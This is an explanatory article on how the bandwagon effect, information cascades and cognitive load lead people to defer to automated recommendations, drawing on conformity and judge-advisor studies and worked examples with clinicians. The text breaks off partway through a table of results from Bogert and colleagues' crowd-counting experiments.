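# How the Bandwagon Effect and High Cognitive Load Lead People to Defer to Automated Recommendations

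## What deference to automated recommendations is and how it is measured

An automated recommendation is an answer or action that an algorithm or AI system proposes to a person who makes the final decision. Deference means adopting that recommendation, correct or not, in place of one's own judgment. The bandwagon effect may lead people to defer because others seem to have accepted the recommendation already, and high cognitive load may do so by leaving them little attention for checking it. Both influences are hard to detect because people who accept a recommendation for different reasons produce the same record.

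Suppose five clinicians on a busy shift are reviewing a patient whose chest X-ray the hospital's software has marked as pneumonia. All five accept the diagnosis. The radiologist read the film before looking at the software's output and had already diagnosed pneumonia. The emergency physician is unsure, but she knows the software has a better record than she does on films like this one, so she accepts its answer. The resident has doubts, but he sees that three colleagues have signed off and infers that they must have checked. The locum thinks the film looks clear but does not want to contradict the whole team on his first day. The night registrar has nine patients waiting and accepts the diagnosis without opening the film.

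### Social reasons for accepting

Conformity is changing one's answer or behaviour to match that of others, and both the resident and the locum conform. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that most investigators had grouped many different social factors together as "group" influence. Psychologists still use the distinction in the paper's title. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers as evidence of what is correct, as the resident does. Normative influence is following others to gain acceptance or avoid the discomfort of disagreeing, as the locum does. According to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, so the resident now believes that the patient has pneumonia. The locum probably doesn't,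 and he might well give his own reading if asked again in confidence.

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt a choice or belief more readily as one sees more people hold it. The economist Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, wanted to fit the wish to be "in style" into the theory of demand. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Bandwagons and Market Demand*, quote his definition, which is roughly the amount by which demand for a good rises because other people are also consuming it. The "because" matters. If a shop sells a thousand coats of a fashionable kind, some of the buyers would have bought the coat anyway, and they are no part of the effect. To find a bandwagon effect among the clinicians, a researcher would have to vary the number of signatures on the file and see whether acceptance rises with it. (If later signers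 ignore their own reading altogether, their signatures add no new information, and economists speak of an information cascade.)

### What "load" can mean

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on a person's limited working memory and attention. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older complaint that researchers on human-computer interaction understand it only vaguely, partly because experimenters raise load in at least four ways that are easy to confuse.

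Task difficulty is how likely a person is to get the answer wrong unaided. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs, from 15 to 5,000, and made each easy picture by zooming in on a corner of a hard one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) made its task harder by lengthening a maze, while keeping the quality of the AI's predictions the same.

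Time pressure reduces the time available for a task without changing the task itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, half of them with a 10-second countdown. They acknowledge that pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases waiting, so a countdown may not produce the same behaviour.

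Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Human-factors researchers have mostly linked it to multitasking, as when the registrar takes phone calls while reading a film. A second task draws attention away even when both tasks are easy and there is no deadline. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the output takes a lot of work to verify.

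A task's complexity also depends on how much information a person has to combine. Twelve laboratory values may be hard to consider together even if each is easy to read. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a common convention of four variables for low complexity, eight for medium and twelve for high, though medical datasets can have hundreds. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) also includes the number of steps in a task and the number of distinct sources a person must consult. Figliè and colleagues use a scheme that also covers how much the pieces of information depend on one another and whether they change over time. They varied the number of pieces and separately asked 134 industrial decision-makers to rate their own mental workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX. Measuring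 the two separately is sensible because the same twelve values will burden a novice more than a veteran.

These differences affect what a result means. People's own answers get worse on harder tasks, so relying more on good advice is reasonable even when they have plenty of time and no other task. A countdown can worsen their answers too, as it did for the pathologists when they worked unaided, but it also leaves less time to check the advice. Greater reliance on harder problems therefore does not by itself show that overloaded people stop checking.

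### The judge-advisor experiment and weight on advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, sees advice and then answers again. The design is useful because the first answer records what the person thought before seeing the advice. Researchers first used it to study advice from other people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how they then applied it to AI advice in a wave of studies that began around 2020.

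When the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and gives a final answer of 150, they have moved 50 out of a possible 100, which gives a value of 0.5. Staying at 100 gives 0, and adopting 200 gives 1. Values outside that range also occur. A final answer of 250 gives 1.5, and moving away from the advice, to 80, gives −0.2.

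The ratio can be extreme when the first answer is close to the advice. With a guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 105, the weight is 2.5, and if the guess equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers often clip values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide part of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a version with absolute distances that always stays within that range. This version ignores direction, so someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 200 and moves down to 50 gets the same score, 0.25, as someone who moves up to 125.

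In their first experiment, Bogert and colleagues dropped 14 people who had either taken the advice completely every time or ignored it every time, which left 530. The excluded group was small, but it may have included the most deferential people in the sample. In the first two of their three experiments, the advice was always the true count, so a weight of 1 was the best possible response. A high weight on advice in those experiments is therefore evidence of deference but not of error.

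Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, and about 0.3 as the weight people typically give. The 0.5 figure assumes the advisor is about as accurate as the person. For two independent and unbiased estimates, the weight on the advice that minimises expected squared error is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the person's and the advisor's error variances. Equal variances give 0.5, but if the person's typical error is twice the advisor's, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on the absolute-distance version of the measure. That looks like more than people usually give to human advice, but whether it was too much depends on how accurate the AI was. It was highly accurate on about half of these images and made substantial errors on the rest.

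### Switching, agreement and error in yes-or-no decisions

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a person cannot move partway toward the AI's answer, so researchers measure deference by counting cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also sorts the disagreements by who was right, which distinguishes switches that correct an error from those that introduce one.

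An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Two doctors read the same 100 films, first alone and then with software that is right on 87 of them. Each doctor alone is right on 83. Each doctor's first answers match the software's on 80 films, 75 of them right and 5 wrong, and the doctor keeps those answers. On the other 20 films, the software is right 12 times and the doctor 8 times. Each doctor switches to the software's answer on 11 of these 20. Doctor A switches on 9 of the 12 films where the software is right and 2 of the 8 where it is wrong, while Doctor B switches on 5 of the 12 and 6 of the 8.

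| Measure | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the software | 91% | 91% |
| Switches, out of 20 disagreements | 55% | 55% |
| Wrong advice followed, out of all 13 wrong recommendations | 54% | 85% |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 8 cases where the doctor was first right | 25% | 75% |
| Right advice followed, out of 12 cases where the doctor was first wrong | 75% | 42% |
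| Final accuracy | 90% | 82% |

A doctor who never looked at the software would still agree with it on 80% of the films, as the radiologist did in the hospital case, so at most 11 points of a 91% agreement rate can be deference. A high agreement rate also doesn't show that the software led the doctor into error. Doctor A agrees with the software 91% of the time and is more accurate than either the software or himself alone, while Doctor B agrees just as often but would have done slightly better without it.

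Over-reliance means following a recommendation when it is wrong. Its rate can be calculated from the table in two ways, using either the final answer alone or also the answer given before the advice. Doctor A followed seven of the 13 wrong recommendations, a rate of 54%, but he had already made five of those seven errors before he saw any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the two approaches about equally common: ten studies scored reliance by the final answer alone, and ten looked at whether people corrected themselves or kept their answer when they disagreed with the AI.

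Figliè and colleagues list three tests for excessive reliance, and they give different results in this example. The first test counts reliance as excessive if the acceptance rate exceeds the AI's accuracy. Both doctors are over-reliant by this test, since they accept 91% of suggestions and the AI is right 87% of the time. The second counts it as excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which neither doctor does. The third compares harmful switches with helpful ones, each as a share of the opportunities to make them, and finds only Doctor B over-reliant. The third test seems the most informative, but it requires every participant to give an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

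Rosbach and colleagues also scored each pathologist's estimate of the percentage of tumour cells by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 560 AI-aided assessments, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 overturned a correct answer. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but they divided by all 560 assessments, including those where this error could not happen because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The rate among cases where it could happen must be higher. However, some of the 67 switches may have happened without the AI's influence, because the pathologists had given their first answers two weeks earlier and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the average distance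 from the true percentage fell with AI support, from 13.55 to 11.74 points when there was no countdown.

Such counts also cover only one form of automation bias, errors of commission, in which a person adopts wrong output. If the software had left a diseased film unmarked and the registrar had missed the disease for that reason, that would be an error of omission. A design that shows people an explicit recommendation on every case is poorly suited to finding errors of omission.

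The experiments also differ from work on the ward. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 used novices rather than experts. People who have just committed to an answer may resist advice that they would have accepted without checking if it had been on the screen from the start. Weight on advice and switch fraction can't be calculated for the night registrar, who formed no view of the film.

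### Warranted deference

To call something over-reliance, researchers need to know the right answer, which the person did not have at the time. If the patient turns out not to have pneumonia, the emergency physician followed wrong advice, but following the AI was still a sound decision because it had the better record. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and counts it as over-reliance only if that probability is higher than the rational decision-maker's.

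Suppose nothing about the films or patients in the invented example indicates which of the 20 disagreements are the software's mistakes. The best policy is then to follow the software in all 20, since it is right in 12 of them. Final accuracy would be 87%, but a count made in hindsight would still record the other eight as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues also distinguish between the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Doctor B follows the software exactly as often as Doctor A but gets eight fewer films right because she follows it in the wrong cases, and telling her to trust it less would not correct that.

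Philosophers disagree about whether people should still weigh their own reasons when a more reliable source gives them an answer. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes the view that the output of a demonstrably superior system should replace the user's reasons altogether. On this view, if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing in the user's judgment will tend to lower accuracy. Doctor B, for example, reached 82% against the software's 87%. Lange rejects the view, partly because an AI may not have considered everything the user knows. Doctor A's 90% shows that such knowledge can make a user more accurate than the software. Lange argues that users should instead treat the output as one strong reason among their own.

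In practice this means deferring by default unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange admits that this is demanding. The emergency physician could do it if she knew which patients the software had been tested on and had looked at this patient's history. The registrar accepted the same diagnosis, which may well be correct, but he had not looked at anything that could have given him a reason not to defer.

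## Why people copy others, and how copying builds on itself

Some people copy others because they treat others' choices as evidence, like the resident in the hospital example, and some because they want to be accepted, like the locum. Both motives can turn a few early choices into near-unanimity, though the process differs.

### Copying in order to belong

Leibenstein divided demand for a good into two parts. Functional demand comes from the good's own qualities, such as a coat's warmth. Non-functional demand comes from other sources, including how many other people own the coat. The motives he gave for joining a bandwagon are social. In the passage that Gisser and colleagues quote, people buy to get into "the swim of things", to be fashionable, to conform with those they want to associate with, or to seem like "one of the boys", rather than to learn about a good's quality from other buyers.

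This kind of copying feeds on itself, because each new buyer gives the others another reason to buy. Gisser and colleagues show how with a simple model of n identical customers. Each customer buys an amount f(p) at price p for their own reasons, plus c units for every unit that someone else buys. Since all of them end up buying the same amount, q,

q = f(p) + c(n − 1)q, and therefore q = f(p) / (1 − c(n − 1)).

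Suppose c(n − 1) is 0.5, so that each person's purchases rise by half of what the average other customer buys. A price cut that would lead each person to buy one more coat if they ignored each other leads each to buy two more. They each buy one because of the price, another half because the others bought one, another quarter because the others bought that extra half, and so on.

If c(n − 1) is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and above 1 the formula gives a negative number of coats. Leibenstein thought limited incomes ruled this out, since every buyer must at some point stop responding to what others buy. In a 1991 model, however, the economist Gary Becker let the bandwagon effect grow so strong that demand rises with price over some range. Gisser and colleagues side with Leibenstein. They found 101 articles citing Becker's model, none with evidence of such a demand curve, and the one estimate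 of bandwagon demand they knew of, for personalised licence plates, showed sales falling as the price rose. Leibenstein's limit applies only to things that cost money, so it does not restrict how many opinions a person can adopt or how many diagnoses a doctor can sign.

Copying can also make a group's behaviour depend heavily on one member. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold models of consumer demand*, analysed bandwagons among buyers who know only how much people bought in the previous period. In a threshold model, each person joins once enough others have joined. Suppose ten doctors are considering a new drug. One will prescribe it unprompted, one needs to see a single colleague prescribe it first, one needs to see two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up prescribing it. Now suppose the doctor who needed to see one colleague needs to see two instead. The first doctor prescribes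 the drug and nobody follows. Someone comparing the two groups would see ten prescribers in one and a single prescriber in the other, and might easily conclude that the doctors held very different views of the drug, although the groups differ only in one doctor's threshold.

### Agreeing with a majority that is plainly wrong

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a given line. The task was easy enough that people who did it without a group averaged well under one error each. In the experiment, each group had only one real participant, and the others, usually eight, worked for Asch. They answered aloud, and Asch always had the participant answer just after them. On 12 of the 18 trials, they all gave the same answer, which was wrong by a wide margin. Asch (1952) measured the majority's effect by counting participants' errors in its direction.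 He also asked participants why they had yielded or held out, because the error count could not show whether they believed their answers.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students at New York University. They used three confederates because Asch had found three about as effective as eight. Each student judged one series of lines with the lines in view and another from memory. With Asch's pattern of 12 wrong majorities in 18 trials per series, each student had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

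| Condition | Average errors following the majority, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the best groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on a signed sheet to hand in | 1.38 |

Students followed the majority on an average of 3 trials in 12 when the lines were in full view and the others were in the room. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a textbook chapter, later experiments of this type found considerable conformity everywhere, though there was somewhat less in North America after the 1950s and some variation between cultures.

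In the anonymous condition, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show what the other three had chosen, but an accomplice controlled the lights. Hiding the students from one another reduced their errors by only about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard note that these students still made more errors than people who judge lines alone, and infer that they were taking the others' answers as evidence. That is plausible, but it probably does not account for all 5.92 errors, because many of the students had not realised that nobody could identify their answers, and some may still have worried about looking foolish.

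The prize had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the anonymous students that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Each student's errors counted against the group, so following a wrong majority reduced everyone's chance of winning, yet errors more than doubled. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said without prompting that they felt obligated to the others, while none in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that belonging to even a trivial group greatly increases normative influence.

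The prize might also have made the others' answers look more careful, which would increase informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard reply that the others seemed motivated and able to answer correctly in both conditions. The remarks about obligation support them, but each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Writing down an answer first made students much less likely to copy. The effect was as strong when they kept an unsigned sheet as when they had to hand in a signed one, perhaps because they thought others could see what they had written. Writing on an erasable pad that only they would see had a smaller effect. These results give some support to the worry that judge-advisor experiments understate deference.

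Students copied slightly more in the series they judged from memory than in the series with the lines in view. The order of the two series made a larger difference. Students who began with the memory series averaged 5.71 errors over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that giving in once makes it easier to give in again. If so, copying can build on itself within one person as well as across a group.

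According to Macmillan's textbook, Asch thought the influence in his experiments was more normative than informational. Deutsch and Gerard put more weight on information. To show that information could influence people without any social pressure, they imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result. That person might well change their mind because they trust the instrument, without seeking anyone's approval.

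### How an information cascade forms

In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that people could end up copying one another even if they cared only about being right. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues describe the standard model in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. The correct answer is either A or B, and both are equally likely at the start. Each person receives a private signal, independent of everyone else's, which is right two times in three. People then choose one after another, seeing all the earlier choices but none of the signals behind them.

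Under Bayes' rule, a person updates the odds that A is correct by multiplying them by the ratio of the new evidence's probability if A is correct to its probability if B is correct. A signal for A multiplies the odds by (2/3)/(1/3), or 2, and a signal for B halves them.

1. The first person starts at odds of 1 to 1 and follows their signal. Suppose they choose A. Everyone now knows that their signal was for A, and the odds are 2 to 1.
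2. The second person chooses A if their own signal is for A, since the odds are then 4 to 1. If it is for B, the two signals cancel and the odds return to 1 to 1. Assume that people break such ties by following their own signal. The second choice then reveals the second signal too.
3. If the first two people both choose A, the third faces odds of 4 to 1 before looking at their own signal. A signal for A raises the odds to 8 to 1, and a signal for B lowers them to 2 to 1. Either way A is the better choice.
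4. The fourth person sees three choices for A but can learn nothing from the third, because the third person would have chosen A whatever their signal. The odds are still 4 to 1, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third and also chooses A.

Everyone after that does the same. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel and the third person begins again from 1 to 1. A cascade therefore starts with the first matching pair. Each pair is right together with probability 4/9, wrong together with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. Splits only delay the outcome, and by the tenth person the chance that no cascade has started is below 2%. Right cascades are four times as likely as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. For signals that are right with probability q, the general formula is

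probability of a wrong cascade = (1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

The table compares this with what the same signals could achieve if people reported them independently and took a majority vote.

| Method | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| Cascade, however many people join | 20% |
| Majority of 5 independent signals | 21% |
| Majority of 11 independent signals | 12% |
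| Majority of 21 independent signals | 6% |
| Majority of 41 independent signals | 1.4% |

A thousand people in a cascade are thus about as reliable as five people who vote independently, even though deferring is the best choice for each person who joins. The third person, whose own signal favors B, still has a two-in-three chance of being right by choosing A. But choosing A hides that signal from everyone further down the line, who could have learned from it. As more people do the same, the group ends up using almost none of the information its members hold.

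The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on how people break ties. If the second person tosses a coin when the signals conflict, the second choice is weaker evidence, and the chance rises from 20% to 29%. If the second person always sides with the first, the whole group is wrong whenever the first person is, which is 33% of the time.

The model also assumes that people recognise a cascade when they are in one. Someone who sees ten people choose A and treats each choice as a separate signal will put the odds that A is right at 1,024:1, when they are really 4:1. People who understand how the cascade formed will abandon it on fairly modest evidence. For example, a specialist whose signal is right nine times in ten and points to B should choose B, because that signal lowers the odds for A from 4:1 to 4:9.

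### Why cascades break in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the model in 1997 with groups of six and signals that were right two times in three. Most people followed a cascade against their own signal. But Goeree and colleagues report that participants whose signal contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose signal agreed with the cascade did so too, presumably out of confusion or carelessness. Goeree and colleagues count a cascade that lasted to the end in 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences, and at least one broken cascade in 27%.

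A cascade that starts with the third of six people has few guesses left in which to break, so those figures could make cascades look more stable than they are. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, mostly students at Caltech and UCLA. A die roll selected one of two urns, and each participant privately saw the colour of one ball from it. They then guessed the urn in turn, and everyone could see every guess on screen. Participants earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. In some sessions the ball's colour indicated the correct urn six times in nine, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment, and in others five times in nine.

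The standard theory predicts that almost every sequence of 20 or 40 people will settle into a single permanent cascade, but only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 did. Cascades usually formed, collapsed after a few choices and formed again. Sequences of 40 people averaged 7.5 cascades of about two choices each with the weaker signal, and 3.7 cascades of about eight choices each with the stronger one.

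Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a signal against it, so the breaks were far from random. These people may have given their own signal too much weight compared with the earlier choices. Or they may have just been careless, and more so when an error cost less. Suppose a cascade has just begun and signals are right six times in nine. A person with a contrary signal earns 70 cents on average by following and 40 cents by breaking away, so breaking costs 30 cents. For a person whose signal agrees with the cascade, breaking costs 70 cents. With the weaker signal, breaking on a contrary signal costs only 10 cents, and cascades broke more often in those sessions.

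Goeree and colleagues fitted a model in which people make a mistake less often the more they stand to lose by it, and the model predicted much of this pattern. They then added a parameter for base-rate neglect, which here means giving too little weight to what earlier choices imply and too much to one's own signal. The parameter was statistically significant. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the raw rate of breaking overstates how far people overweight their own evidence.

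Cascades can still be very stable when the incentive to follow others is strong enough. In one additional session, with 20 people and signals that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences contained a cascade that never broke. Though only one session, this is a reason for caution about claiming that people generally trust themselves too much to form lasting cascades.

A person who breaks a cascade usually loses money but helps those who come later. Most of the breakers held contrary signals, so the next person can learn something from a break about a signal that would otherwise have stayed hidden. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by a right one, while fewer than 6% of the right cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one. In Goeree and colleagues' model, beliefs eventually converge on the truth if the line of people is long enough. But nearly four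 in five of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by another wrong one, so a group of ordinary size could easily finish before it corrected itself.

### Discomfort, reputation and belonging

In these experiments, people earned money only for being right and communicated only through a computer. The Bayesian model makes similar assumptions and leaves out the discomfort of contradicting a room full of people, the effect of a mistake on someone's reputation, and the wish to belong.

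However, social pressure does not explain all the copying in Asch's experiment. Suppose a student facing three confederates believes that everyone in the room, himself included, judges such lines correctly 99 times in 100, and that any errors are independent. If all three give the same answer and it differs from his, Bayes' rule puts the odds that they are right at 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, so he should adopt their answer every time. Deutsch and Gerard likewise wrote that the majority's unanimity ought to be overwhelming evidence, except that the student can see the lines for himself.

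If this reading is right, it is puzzling that students held out on three quarters of the trials with the lines in view. They may have given too much weight to what they saw themselves, like some of the people who broke cascades. They may also have suspected that something had misled the other three at once, such as a misunderstood instruction or the angle from which they saw the card. Errors with a shared source are correlated, and in the extreme case the three answers would count as only one, leaving the student with one answer on each side and even odds.

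The Bayesian model is less able to explain why the prize of theatre tickets led to more errors. The lines and the majority's answers were the same with and without the prize. Because the model assumes that people care only about accuracy, it could explain the extra errors only if the prize had made the others seem much more reliable, and that would not explain why students spoke of obligation.

Concern for reputation can similarly lead professionals to copy each other. A fund manager who loses money on an investment that everyone else also made may be blamed less than one who made the same loss alone. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) tested a version of the experiment that rewarded people for conforming. They had in mind proceedings where people have an incentive to report what others report, and they observed substantial cascades.

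In the model, even a very small reward for agreeing could raise a cascade's error rate from one in five to one in three. When the second person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the odds are exactly even, so any reward for agreeing is enough to make the second person copy the first. The second person then copies the first whatever their own signal, as does everyone after them, and the cascade starts one person earlier.

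Social motives also make other people's choices harder to interpret. In the Bayesian model, everyone can work out that the third person's choice adds no information and discount it. But on the hospital ward, the resident cannot tell whether a colleague signed for the locum's reasons or the radiologist's, and may count two opinions where there was only one.

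## What cognitive load does to checking and advice-taking

In the hospital example, the night registrar accepted the diagnosis without opening the film because he had nine patients waiting, not because of his colleagues' signatures. Opening the film would have taken time and attention that the other patients needed, so it was worthwhile only if it was likely enough to improve the diagnosis. Cognitive load can affect both what a person gives up by checking and how much the check achieves.

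### A simple model of checking

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A person receives a recommendation and can either accept it or check it first. Checking pays if

(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the advice) × stake > effort

The stake is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and effort is measured in the same units. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, checking raises accuracy to 90%, the stake is 10 and checking takes 0.6 in effort. Checking then gains 0.10 × 10, or 1.0, which is more than the effort, so it is worthwhile. Under load, the person notices fewer of the advice's mistakes and finds each check more tiring. If checking now raises accuracy only to 85% and takes 0.9 in effort, it gains only 0.5, so the person does better by deferring.

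| | Without load | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when deferring | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when checking | 90% | 85% |
| Value of deferring | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Value of checking, minus effort | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Stake above which checking pays | 6 | 18 |

In this example, the loss of accuracy matters more than the extra effort. If load only raised the effort of checking from 0.6 to 0.9, checking would still be worthwhile because the gain would remain 1.0. If load only lowered the accuracy of checking to 85%, the gain would fall to 0.5, less than the original effort of 0.6. A registrar who opens the film but is too distracted to notice a faint shadow gains little from checking.

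Even for a busy person, it is still worth checking when a mistake would be serious enough. With a stake of 20, checking under load gains 1.0 and takes 0.9 in effort. People may also sensibly defer on an easy task with plenty of time if the advice is good. If the advice is right 95% of the time and checking would raise that to 97%, the gain is only 0.2 at the original stake of 10.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the experiment with longer and shorter mazes in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied on the AI less when verifying its answer took less effort than solving the task themselves. Raees and Papangelis also report that people over-rely less when they have much to gain from a correct answer.

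The model assumes that the person knows how accurate the advice is. If a registrar believes the software is right 90% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time, he will see no benefit in a check that would raise his accuracy to 90%. Load could make such misjudgments more common, because keeping track of a system's mistakes takes attention. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people update their trust in an AI from one trial to the next, and reports evidence that load affects some of the ways they do this but not others.

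### Why load can also make people ignore advice

People who already have an answer can also keep it and ignore the advice. Using advice takes effort because they have to read it, compare it with their own answer and decide how far to move. Suppose a person's own answer is right 70% of the time, the advice is right 80% of the time, and a right answer is worth 10 points. Adopting the advice then gains 1 point on average. If the effort of reading and weighing it is equivalent to losing 0.4 points, the person should use the advice. If load raises that to 1.2 points, they should keep their own answer, so in this case load makes them defer less.

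*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that sometimes withhold advice, uses the term "cognitive burden" for the recurring effort of processing an AI's advice and reconciling it with one's own judgment. It cites research in which people took less algorithmic advice when it took more effort to process. It suggests that for users who consider themselves experts, part of the burden comes from repeatedly deciding whether to trust the system.

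The effect of load should therefore depend on which response takes the least effort. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start and one click accepts it, deferring is easiest, and load should increase deference. If the person has already answered, keeping that answer is easiest, and load may reduce deference. Judge-advisor experiments could fail to show the effect of load on someone like the registrar, or even show the opposite effect.

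People also learn to ignore systems that raise too many false alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses the crew member who would monitor cybersecurity alerts on a submarine. According to figures it cites from the company Vectra AI, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and consider 83% to be false positives. It also cites rates of invalid alarms in hospitals ranging from 85% to 99.4%.

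If 83% of alerts are false, an operator who dismisses every alert unread will be right 83% of the time, though the few real alarms may matter far more than the false ones. Conklin and colleagues expect chronic overload to make operators either abandon the display or approve whatever it shows. They offer no data of their own on this, but both responses would save the operator from having to judge each alert.

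### Copying other people when the task is hard

Asch's participants had little to gain from judging the lines correctly. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, used a similar procedure but varied how difficult the task was and how important it seemed. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the design. Each participant saw a photograph of one person, then a lineup of four, and called out the number of the person from the photograph, who might now be wearing different clothes. Two confederates answered first, and on 26 trials both gave the same wrong number.

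In the easy condition, participants saw the photograph for five seconds and the lineup for ten. In the difficult condition, they saw the photograph for half a second and the lineup for one second. The researchers told some participants that the task measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told the others that it was a pilot study and that the decisions were not very important.

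On the easy task, participants who thought the task was important copied the confederates less than those who did not. On the difficult task, they copied more, and a second study found the same for difficult judgments. The textbook explains that people who went along with an obviously wrong answer when little was at stake probably wanted to fit in, and that higher stakes made them rely on what they saw. It explains that people who had only glimpsed the face and badly wanted to be right used the others' answers as evidence.

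An invented example shows why the others' answers would be valuable. Suppose that after such a glimpse, people pick the right face 40% of the time and each of the three wrong faces 20% of the time. A participant has one face in mind, but the two people before him both name another. If everyone's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that the others are right and a 25% chance that he is, so copying them would double his chance of being right. He also can't easily check their answer, because he can no longer see the photograph. In the checking model, he would gain almost nothing by checking, so it wouldn't be worth the effort however high the stakes.

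Different incentives may explain why the results on the easy task differ from those of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which a prize led students to make many more errors in judging lines. Baron and colleagues rewarded each person's own accuracy, which gave participants a reason to disagree. Deutsch and Gerard's prize depended on the whole group's score, and several students said they felt obligated to the others.

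Baron and colleagues varied how much participants could see and gave them only one task, so their experiment concerns difficulty rather than load. It does suggest that telling people a decision is important won't reliably make them more independent, and may make them more likely to defer if they can't judge the answer themselves.

### Trusting an algorithm or a crowd on hard questions

In 2021, Bogert and colleagues tested whether task difficulty affects reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on other people. In three online experiments, a total of 1,500 participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The researchers attributed the advice to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other people". Only the label differed, so any difference in how participants used the advice had to come from what they thought of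 its source.

Participants were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard photographs, as the researchers intended. In the first experiment, each person received advice from only one source, either a crowd or an algorithm. On easy photographs, labeling the advice as the algorithm's rather than the crowd's raised the weight people gave it by 0.108. Compared with easy photographs, hard ones raised the weight on the crowd's advice by 0.132 and on the algorithm's by 0.168. Difficulty therefore increased reliance on the algorithm by 0.036 more than it increased reliance on the crowd.

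| Experiment | Advice | Weight added by the algorithm label | Further weight on hard photographs (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always correct | 0.108 | 0.036 (0.004 to 0.068) |
| 2 | Always correct | 0.027, not significant | 0.038 (0.002 to 0.074) |
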